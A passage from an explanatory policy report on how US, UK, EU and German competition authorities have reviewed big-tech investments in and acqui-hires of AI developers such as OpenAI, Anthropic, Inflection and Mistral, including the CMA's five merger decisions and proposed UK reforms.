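Ferguson became chairman the following week and inherited a separate inquiry into Microsoft that, unlike the study, could lead to a case against the company. The FTC had opened it in November 2024 after more than a year of informal interviews, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). It covers cloud computing, software licensing and AI.

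Part of the FTC's Microsoft probe concerns the OpenAI partnership. Holmes reported in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that officials had asked Microsoft's rivals about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The FTC also asked Microsoft for data on the cost of training models, going back to 2016.

About a third of those questions dealt with AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). They reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor. This concern fits a document in the staff study, in which executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. The FTC did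 not reveal whether that company was Microsoft. Microsoft has since released larger models of its own, so the partnership may have delayed this competition instead of ending it.

The investigation continued after the change of government. Bloomberg (2025) reported that FTC staff were still meeting companies in March 2025. In early 2026, FTC staff sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. The staff wanted evidence on whether Microsoft made Windows and Office harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds, and on how it bundled AI into those products. The questions about bundling recall the Justice Department's case of the late 1990s, which concerned Microsoft building its web browser into Windows to weaken a rival, Netscape.

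The inquiry has moved slowly. Feiner's *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* described it as still open around June 2026. That October, US technology managers surveyed in Woollacott's *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (2026) were still asking regulators to act on Microsoft's licensing fees. By early December, the FTC appeared to have neither brought a case nor closed the inquiry. Two years is not long for an investigation of this size, but the AI market has changed considerably in that time.

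### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Large companies have also taken over much of a start-up without buying it, by hiring its leaders and many of its engineers and paying to license its technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept in June 2024, and Google with Character.AI that August. In each case the start-up's chief executive took a senior AI job at the larger company. Press reports in 2024 and 2025 indicated that federal enforcers were looking into all three deals, but no public case appears to have followed.

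These deals are difficult to address through merger control. Section 7 covers purchases of shares or assets, and enforcers have long treated an exclusive licence as an asset. But a non-exclusive licence usually does not require advance notice, and employees are not assets that a company can buy. The start-up may also survive in some form, so the companies can argue that no competitor has disappeared.

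In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to a non-exclusive licence with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer moved to Nvidia. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report in September that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had asked the department and the FTC to examine this and similar deals, which they called de facto mergers. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC had begun to look at whether companies designed such deals to escape review.

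The likely penalty is small. 许 reports in *规避反垄断审查？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the department could fine Nvidia but was not expected to undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. The maximum fine for failing to notify a merger is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year of violation would cost Nvidia about $19 million, roughly a thousandth of the $20 billion it reportedly paid. Nvidia does not seem to have been deterred. In August 2026, the same site reported that Nvidia planned to buy a $6 billion licence from the AI developer Poolside and hire more than 100 employees.

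Licensing would make such deals more tempting. If only four firms were licensed to build frontier AI, a promising team without a licence would have little hope of competing with them, and they would be its natural buyers.

### The partnerships by late 2026

The contracts the staff read in 2024 are out of date. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing needs, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Some sales of OpenAI's models to outside developers stayed exclusive to Microsoft's cloud. The companies may have changed some of these terms since.

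Anthropic's contracts are easier to follow because the company filed to go public on 26 October, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and joined Nasdaq in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) put Amazon's investment at $18 billion and Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's cloud at $110 billion or more through April 2036. Google has pledged up to $40 billion, and Anthropic has agreed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years, according to the investment site Parameter.

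| Partnership | Invested by January 2025 | Position since | Cloud commitment by January 2025 | Commitment since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | Stake of about 27% | "Billions" | $250 billion more |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | $18 billion invested | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | Up to $40 billion pledged | At least $3 billion | $200 billion |

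The commitments have grown much faster than the investments, but so have the developers' other purchases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Amazon and Google would account for a little under two fifths of that. Another deal for Nvidia-based computers at SpaceX is worth up to $45 billion, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. Anthropic held $131 billion in cash, so it can probably bargain with its suppliers far better than it could in 2023.

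Anthropic's investors don't appear to have taken control of it. The founders hold a special share that Mowshowitz expects to keep them in charge. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%. But Anthropic has become more dependent on the cloud companies for customers. Their marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud company that sells Anthropic's models beside its own can see which models its customers use, and perhaps steer those customers towards its own. The FTC staff listed such steering as a question for future work, but the agency does not seem to have published a follow-up study.

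Circular spending has also spread. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, is financing Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes at 9% interest.

The FTC study probably caused few of these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic took on more suppliers mainly because they needed more computing power than one company could provide. Scrutiny may have had some effect on Microsoft, which gave up its observer seat at OpenAI while the FTC and several foreign authorities were examining the partnership, but Microsoft said it would still receive information from OpenAI.

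The study was more useful as a source of facts, because it showed officials which clauses to ask for. Section 6(b) would work just as well in a market with licensed developers. The agency could demand every licensee's contracts each year and notice early if the contracts began to favour the same few partners.

A 6(b) study cannot force companies to change their contracts. Google still competes with Anthropic in frontier models while reportedly owning about 14% of it and supplying much of its computing power. No FTC order prevents Google from using Anthropic's confidential information to build competing products.

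## The UK merger decisions on five AI partnerships

A UK merger review can go further than the FTC's study because it can end with an order that stops or undoes a deal. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the CMA ruled on five deals between large technology companies and AI developers. It found that four were not mergers under UK law. It found that the fifth, in which Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, was a merger, but cleared it. This was the only case in which the CMA reached a view on whether the deal harmed competition.

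### The UK merger test

The CMA first considers control. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger happens when two businesses "cease to be distinct", usually because one gains control of the other. UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect a firm's policy, for example by vetoing its plans. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes. A controlling interest usually means a majority of the votes. A firm's policy means how it behaves in its market, including its strategy. A company creates a new merger, which the CMA can review, when it moves up a level, but not when it gains more influence within the same level.

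The CMA has no formula for telling the levels apart. It looks at votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts, and at how the companies deal with each other in practice. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a contract to supply computing power or distribute models can give a cloud provider material influence if it makes the developer dependent on that provider. Signs of this would include exclusivity and limits on how the developer may sell its own technology.

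If one firm has gained control of another, the CMA checks whether the deal is large enough to review. In 2024 a deal qualified if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or if the two firms together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal had increased that share. The CMA had wide freedom to choose the product or service and how to measure the share. It can send a completed deal to an in-depth investigation only within four months of the deal or of the main facts becoming known.

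The CMA only then asks whether the deal would substantially lessen competition. Its initial review takes up to 40 working days. If it finds a realistic prospect of harm, it normally opens an in-depth investigation, after which it can prohibit the deal.

Companies do not have to notify the CMA of a merger, so a team of its officials looks for deals worth investigating. The CMA often gathers most of its evidence before it formally opens an inquiry, which is why two of these inquiries officially lasted only a day.

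| Deal | Inquiry opened | Decision | Question that ended the case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 16 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Control | Possible stake under 1%, no board seat |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 16 July 2024 | 4 September 2024 | Competition | Inflection's chatbot had at most 5% of UK visits |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 8 August 2024 | 27 September 2024 | Size | UK turnover not above £70 million, no 25% share found |
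| Google–Anthropic | 24 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | Control | Non-voting shares, no board seat, other suppliers |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 4 March 2025 | 5 March 2025 | Control | Material influence since 2019, no de facto control |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The OpenAI case began on 17 November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and Microsoft offered them jobs. By the evening of 21 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back and replace most of the board. The CMA suspected that Microsoft, which appeared to have helped Altman return, might now control OpenAI.

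The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI from 8 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. It formally opened its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day (CMA, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). The full decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), dates the investigation from December 2023, so the work took almost 15 months.

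The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its initial $1 billion investment in July 2019, and Microsoft acknowledged this during the investigation. The CMA therefore had to decide whether that influence had since become de facto control.

By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, but its formal rights were modest. It had the vetoes that large investors usually get and could not appoint a director. The agreements of 2019 and 2021 had let it appoint one to the board of OpenAI's non-profit, but it never did. In practice it had more influence than these rights gave it. The CMA found cases in which Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy, though the published decision omits most of the details.

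Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had limits. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft, and arranged a large credit line with a group of banks. The non-profit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events of November 2023 but had not driven them. OpenAI's board told Microsoft of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before announcing it, and its reasons had nothing to do with the partnership. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board. Microsoft gave its views on the new directors only through Altman, and those views were not decisive.

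Computing power was probably Microsoft's strongest source of influence over OpenAI. OpenAI had to run its models on Microsoft's cloud, and its computing needs were growing quickly. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of this supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

On 21 January 2025, more than a year into the investigation, Microsoft announced looser terms with OpenAI. Microsoft would have a right of first refusal to supply new computing capacity, and OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with other partners, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a joint venture that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. Microsoft remained the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, the service through which other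 companies build on its models.

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI could still use the technology itself. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API. OpenAI acted more freely in other cases. It made a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have accepted, and it launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers.

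The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. The case may have been close, since the CMA gave particular weight to the January 2025 changes. The CMA assessed whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI at the time of the decision, so a contract the companies rewrote during the investigation could count in their favour. The investigation may have encouraged them to rewrite it, but OpenAI also needed more computing power and had its own reasons to want other suppliers.

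### How the 2019 investment shielded the later ones

Microsoft acknowledged that it had influenced OpenAI since 2019. This conceded little, because the CMA's four-month period for acting on that influence had ended long before. If Microsoft had first gained material influence through its $10 billion investment of January 2023, that investment could have counted as a new merger. OpenAI, by contrast, at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024, OpenAI sent a further submission about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used that position.

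The CMA had two earlier chances to investigate. In 2019 its officials saw no reason to, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI. They decided not to investigate because Microsoft had probably held material influence since 2019 and the new agreement had not changed that.

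UK merger law focuses on the investment that first gives a company its level of control, even if a much larger one follows at the same level. Microsoft invested ten times as much in OpenAI in January 2023 as in July 2019, but its level of control did not change. The CMA could hardly have stopped the 2019 deal either, because OpenAI had no UK sales to meet the turnover test and the CMA would have struggled to find a UK product that both companies supplied. By the time OpenAI mattered to British customers, the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed.

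The same rule probably covers the companies' agreement of October 2025, which gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%. Under its guidance, the CMA usually presumes that more than 25% of the votes gives material influence, but Microsoft already had such influence. Microsoft would have to gain de facto control or a majority before the CMA could review the partnership as a merger.

When the CMA found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger, it wrote that this was not "a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. It had worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, but it never decided whether this had happened or was likely. The CMA can still use the law on abuse of dominance or its powers over firms with strategic market status, though both would require it to establish that Microsoft had market power.

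This gap would matter if a government introduced licences for frontier AI. A cloud provider might have bought influence over a developer years earlier, when the developer was small and had many rivals. A licence could make that influence far more valuable without raising the cloud provider's level of control, so the CMA could not use merger law to reopen the deal.

### The two stakes in Anthropic

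The CMA ended the two Anthropic cases for different reasons. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March 2024, through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. It also had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on important business issues. According to the CMA's summary of the decision, Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. The CMA removed the mention of this right from the full text.

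The consultation rights and supply contracts could in principle have contributed to material influence. The CMA did not decide whether they had, because the deal failed both size tests. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover had not exceeded £70 million in the last financial year. It also measured the supply of several products in several ways, and the two companies' combined share never reached 25%.

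In Google's case the CMA decided the question of control and found none. Google had non-voting shares and no seat on Anthropic's board, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google could consult Anthropic's managers, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Google's contracts to supply computing power and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, mostly on technical matters. The CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

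The CMA left open whether Google and Anthropic together reached 25% of any market. The figures it used in the Inflection case may explain why this was harder to rule out than it was for Amazon. In April 2024, Google's Gemini had 10% to 20% of UK visits to a selection of 14 chatbots and Anthropic's Claude had 5% to 10%, so their combined share could have been above or below 25%. The selection included no Amazon chatbot.

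The CMA's reasoning about Google depended partly on Anthropic's ties to Amazon. Anthropic had other large investors whose interests might differ from Google's, and it could buy computing power from more than one company. This is a good reason to doubt that Google controlled Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether Google's and Amazon's stakes weaken competition. Both companies compete with Anthropic and profit if it does well. The UK control test is about who can influence the developer, so it can miss this shared interest.

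The CMA also learned of some of Google's rights only on 18 April 2024, while it was examining the Amazon deal. The companies had first signed the letter containing those rights in October 2022. A regulator that does not require notification can easily miss terms that companies keep private.

Both decisions predate the current contracts. Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google have grown since then, and its UK sales have almost certainly passed the turnover threshold. Because the CMA found in 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, it could treat any such influence gained later as a new merger. Google is therefore more exposed to a new review than Microsoft, although it seems to have less influence over Anthropic than Microsoft has over OpenAI. The CMA does not appear to have opened a new review.

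### Microsoft and Mistral

The Mistral case was the easiest. Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into shares worth less than 1% of the French company. The bonds were part of a €120 million sale in which Nvidia invested more than Microsoft. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto.

Mistral had also promised to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its main commercial models there. The CMA found that the promise to use Microsoft's cloud covered a "relatively modest" part of the computing power Mistral had under contract. Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and on its own platform. Microsoft and Mistral had discussed joint research, but the CMA thought this unlikely to give Microsoft material influence.

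### Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Press reports put the total at about $650 million. Inflection continued as a company and kept its brand and its chatbot, Pi.

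The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which the Enterprise Act defines as the activities of a business or part of them. The leading case concerned SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry company whose ships Eurotunnel had bought. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a working combination of assets is an enterprise, but that equipment bought or staff hired separately on the open market are not.

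Microsoft argued that it had simply hired people. Each employee chose whether to accept its offer, and some stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft had not taken over Pi or its users, and the former Inflection staff now worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that these staff could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit.

The CMA rejected this in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). AI products quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep improving them, so the team was the core of the business. Microsoft had obtained a group that already shared projects, knowledge and ways of working, and that continued its work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. The CMA thought that the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence.

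UK law can therefore cover a kind of deal that US merger law handles poorly. Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA’s Decision to Clear Microsoft/Inflection* reports an objection from Scanlan, a competition lawyer, who warned that "a vast number of companies" might have to consider whether hiring staff could count as a merger. His concern is reasonable for companies that recruit whole teams. Ordinary hiring is unlikely to count as a merger, because the CMA relied on the fact that nearly the whole team had moved and could continue the same work.

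Microsoft's deal with Inflection met the size test for CMA review only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA used shares of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had no more than 5%, or at most 10% together. Adding ChatGPT raised the combined share to between 60% and 70%. The CMA included it because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, although it could no longer review that influence itself, which Microsoft had gained through a much larger deal.

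The CMA then cleared the deal on competition grounds. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, and its use had barely grown while many rivals gained users. Inflection had promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as a serious threat and could copy features that proved popular. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had looked at the models saw an advantage over those of more established suppliers.

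The CMA considered Inflection's plans as well as its current users, but a similar deal would be even easier to clear if the developer lacked a required licence. Such a developer could have an excellent team but no frontier product on sale. The CMA could treat the team as a business, but it would struggle to show that customers had lost a competitor, because the law had already kept the developer out of the market.

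### The dispute over political pressure

Critics suspected that politics had affected the OpenAI decision. In January 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because he did not share "the strategic direction that this government are taking", according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. Six weeks after a former Amazon executive replaced him, the CMA dropped the OpenAI case. Foxglove, a British campaign group, complained that the regulator had spent more than a year on the case, then found nothing wrong within weeks of the new chair's arrival.

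The earlier decisions weaken this argument. The CMA had closed the Mistral, Inflection, Amazon and Google cases before the government removed Bokkerink, and it closed the Mistral case before the Labour government took office in July 2024. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, signed the OpenAI decision as well as those on Mistral, Amazon and Google. Officials such as Bamford, not the chair, normally decide whether a deal needs an in-depth investigation.

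But pressure could have influenced the CMA before the chair left. The law firm Ashurst says the CMA had been stressing its commitment to the government's growth agenda since late 2024, when it adopted principles that included "pace" and "predictability". The legal test also left room for judgement, because no clear line separates strong material influence from de facto control.

The timing cannot settle the dispute, because Microsoft announced its looser contract with OpenAI on 21 January 2025, the same day that news of Bokkerink's removal became public. From then on, Microsoft had a weaker hold on OpenAI and the CMA had a new chair. The published decision gives a plausible legal reason for the outcome, and no public evidence shows that a minister intervened. Political pressure may still have made the CMA less willing to test a difficult theory against a large American investor.

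### Changes to the UK test

Parliament changed the size tests in January 2025. The turnover threshold rose from £70 million to £100 million, and the CMA gained another test, which Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* calls the "hybrid" test. It applies if one company has at least 33% of the UK supply of some product and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK. The two companies do not have to sell the same thing.

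The hybrid test makes it easier for the CMA to review a cloud provider's investment in a small developer. In September 2024, the CMA found that the Amazon–Anthropic deal did not meet the size thresholds for review, but a similar deal would probably meet the hybrid test. Amazon's share of UK cloud spending may be high enough, and the CMA could also use Amazon's share of spending on one of the many other products it sells. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon had gained material influence over the developer.

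In October 2025 the CMA revised its guidance on which deals it can review. On 20 January 2026 the government proposed more changes in a consultation, the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* (2026). Under current law, the CMA can measure shares of supply by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". The government wants to delete that last option (Latham & Watkins, *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime*, 2026). Without it, the CMA could use website visits, as it did for Inflection, only if they counted as one of the remaining measures, most likely quantity.

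The government also proposed a closed list of factors that can show material influence, but the list may not restrict the CMA much. In *Refining the UK competition regime*, Macfarlanes pointed out that it would include "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements", a very broad category, and concluded that the CMA would still have had grounds to open its AI inquiries. The list would also add a new factor, access to confidential strategic information, which could strengthen some cases against cloud providers. The FTC had found such access in at least one partnership.

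Lawyers and consumer advocates criticised the proposals for different reasons. Cleary Gottlieb complained in *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* that the existing tests make it hard to know whether the CMA can review a deal. Linklaters described the changes in *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* as much more modest than the fixed thresholds that other countries use. Stephen McDonald of the consumer group Which? argued in *DBT's consultation on Refining our Competition Regime* that several proposals lacked supporting evidence. The CMA supported the vast majority of the proposals in its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response.

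The proposals also revived the argument about the CMA's independence. The government wanted to replace the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases with committees of the CMA's board, and to give ministers a formal role in more of the CMA's guidance. A&O Shearman warned that making the CMA more accountable might make it less independent of government. This would be a greater concern in a licensed market, because ministers who had helped choose the developers could also influence how the CMA reviewed those developers' deals. The consultation closed on 31 March 2026, and the proposals do not appear to have become law.

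## European Commission and German reviews of the same partnerships

The European Commission and Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, looked at two of the deals that the CMA examined: Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and its hiring of the Inflection team. Neither got as far as deciding whether they harmed competition, and neither appears to have published a decision on Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic. The Commission has had more effect on the AI market through its rules on dominant firms, which it used in June 2026 to make Meta reopen WhatsApp to competing AI assistants.

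### The EU, UK and German merger tests

The EU Merger Regulation covers only outright mergers and deals that give one company lasting control of another, meaning decisive influence over it. A company can have such influence without a majority of the shares, for example if it can veto the other firm's budget, business plan or choice of senior managers. The usual protections for small investors, such as a veto on winding up the company, do not give an investor decisive influence.

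The EU's test of decisive influence is closer to the UK's de facto control than to material influence. A cloud provider that can affect a developer's plans but not determine them may therefore face a merger review by the UK authority but not by the European Commission.

The companies' combined worldwide turnover must also normally exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. A second set of thresholds lowers these figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million for deals with enough sales in at least three member states. When one company buys control of another, only the buyer and the target count, so the purchase of a start-up with few European customers falls outside the test, however big the buyer is. The Commission also has no equivalent of the UK's share-of-supply test, which the CMA could stretch to cover visits to chatbot websites.

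German merger law is broader than EU law in two respects. It covers investments that give only "competitively significant influence", which an investor can have with less than 25% of the shares. In 2017 Germany also added a test based on purchase price, to cover expensive acquisitions of young companies with few sales, provided the target has substantial operations in Germany.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | Germany |
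|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level of influence covered | Decisive influence | Material influence | Competitively significant influence |
| Main turnover test | €5 billion combined worldwide, and €250 million in the EU for each of two firms | £100 million in the UK for the target | €500 million combined worldwide, and in Germany €50 million for one firm and €17.5 million for another |
| Other routes to a review | Lower figures for deals spread over three member states | 25% share of supply, or the hybrid test | Price above €400 million and substantial operations in Germany |
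| Must companies notify? | Yes | No | Yes |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU looking at Microsoft’s OpenAI investment* (2024). On 28 June Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the key question was whether Microsoft had acquired control "on a lasting basis", and that after a thorough review the Commission had concluded it had not, according to The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*.

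The requirement that control be lasting probably mattered because Microsoft's leverage during the November 2023 crisis did not give it permanent power over OpenAI's strategy. The Commission does not appear to have published its reasoning, so it is hard to tell how it weighed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power, which was the most difficult part of the British case.

OpenAI's revenue might have been too low for the Commission to review the deal anyway. It was reportedly about $28 million in 2022, the year before Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Even the lower EU thresholds require €100 million in Europe alone.

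The Bundeskartellamt had already examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI without announcing its review, and concluded in November 2023 that Microsoft did not have to notify the partnership. This appears to be because OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany in 2019, when Microsoft may have gained significant influence over it with its first investment. The Bundeskartellamt said it would have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

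It also pointed out that, because Microsoft and OpenAI did not belong to the same group, their cooperation had to comply with competition law. The rules on agreements generally do not apply to dealings between a parent company and its subsidiary. By denying that it controlled OpenAI, Microsoft avoided merger review but left its contracts with OpenAI open to challenge.

In March 2024 the Commission sent questions about AI to several large companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok, under its ordinary competition rules. In June it asked for more information about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors, as ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reported. Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024) reported that the Commission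 was also questioning Microsoft's rivals. The Commission also planned to ask about an arrangement under which Google's small Gemini Nano model came pre-installed on some Samsung devices.

Exclusivity can break EU law in two ways. Under Article 102, the Commission would have to show that Microsoft was dominant, probably in cloud computing, and had abused that position. Under Article 101, it would not have to prove dominance, but it would normally have to show that the clause shut rivals out of a significant part of the market. An EU regulation on supply contracts generally exempts a duty to buy from one supplier if neither party has more than 30% of its market and the duty lasts no longer than five years. OpenAI was a very large cloud customer, but a rival provider could still sell to all other customers.

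No public case appears to have followed. The 2025 contract changes, which let OpenAI buy computing power from other companies, removed much of what the Commission had been asking about.

### Microsoft–Inflection and the Illumina–Grail judgment

Vestager also warned in June 2024 that large technology companies should not be able to avoid merger control by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying the company. Inflection was the obvious example, but its turnover was far below the EU thresholds, so the Commission needed member states to refer the case.

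Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to review a deal below the EU thresholds. According to Willkie's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina Grail Acquisition* (2024), its two main purposes were to help countries that had no merger law of their own and to allow a single EU review of a deal that several countries could otherwise have reviewed separately. In 2021 the Commission began to invite requests from countries that had a merger law, for deals that fell below their own thresholds. This gave the Commission a way to review almost any deal, including the purchase of a start-up with no sales.

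The Commission first used the new approach on Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines that wanted to buy Grail, the developer of a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Grail had no European sales. France asked the Commission to review the deal, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request, according to the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). The Commission accepted the request in April 2021. It later prohibited the deal and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it without permission.

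On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission had no power to review the deal, because a country that cannot review a deal under its own merger law cannot refer it to the Commission. The judges rejected the argument that Article 22 was meant to correct gaps in the thresholds. If the thresholds let harmful deals through, the EU's legislators could change them, and ICC Sweden's *Illumina judgment and implications* (2024) notes that the regulation has a special procedure for this. Three days later the Commission withdrew its decisions against Illumina. The ruling came too late to save the merger, because Grail had become independent again in June.

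When the judgment came, the Commission had until 19 September to decide whether to accept requests from seven member states to review the Inflection deal. All seven withdrew their requests, the Commission announced on 18 September in a statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that the deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds and that ACM had no power to examine smaller deals, so after the judgment it could not refer the deal to the Commission.

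The Commission still said it regarded the deal as a merger. It based this view on the assets that had moved to Microsoft and on Inflection's later change of strategy, according to MLex's *Microsoft-Inflection deal to escape EU review despite national requests* (2024).

Germany then checked whether it could review the deal on its own. In November 2024 the Bundeskartellamt concluded that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection by hiring its workforce and gaining use of its most important intellectual property. German merger control can cover such a deal even if no shares change hands. The reported price of about $650 million was above the €400 million threshold, but Inflection had too little business in Germany for the deal to qualify for review.

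Both authorities agreed with the CMA that hiring a whole team can be a merger, but neither could examine the effect on competition. Their inability to do so probably cost European customers little in this case, since the CMA had found no harm, but it would matter more in a future deal involving a stronger developer. A research team without a licence to release frontier AI might have no customers anywhere, and so no turnover to count under the EU test. Germany could still review such a deal if the team worked there, because its guidance treats research in the country as a form of local activity.

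Some member states can still refer small deals to the Commission. Italy, for example, can demand notification of certain deals below its national thresholds. It used this power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides the capacity of AI chips among tasks. The Commission accepted the case after the Illumina judgment and cleared the deal that December, while Nvidia challenged the referral in court. Whether the Commission can review a small AI deal now depends partly on which countries have such a power and choose to use it.

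### Meta's terms for AI assistants on WhatsApp

The rules on dominant firms have no turnover thresholds and do not require a merger. The Commission's most important AI case under these rules concerns Meta's ban on rival assistants in its WhatsApp business service. Businesses use this service to connect their systems to WhatsApp, for instance to send order updates. Until Meta changed the terms in October 2025, some AI companies used it to let people chat with an assistant in WhatsApp.

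The complaints came from small firms: the Californian developer of an assistant called Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The Commission opened proceedings on 4 December 2025. European Interest's *Commission sets out its preliminary view that Meta breached EU antitrust rules* explains that the Commission left Italy out at first because the Italian authority was already acting.

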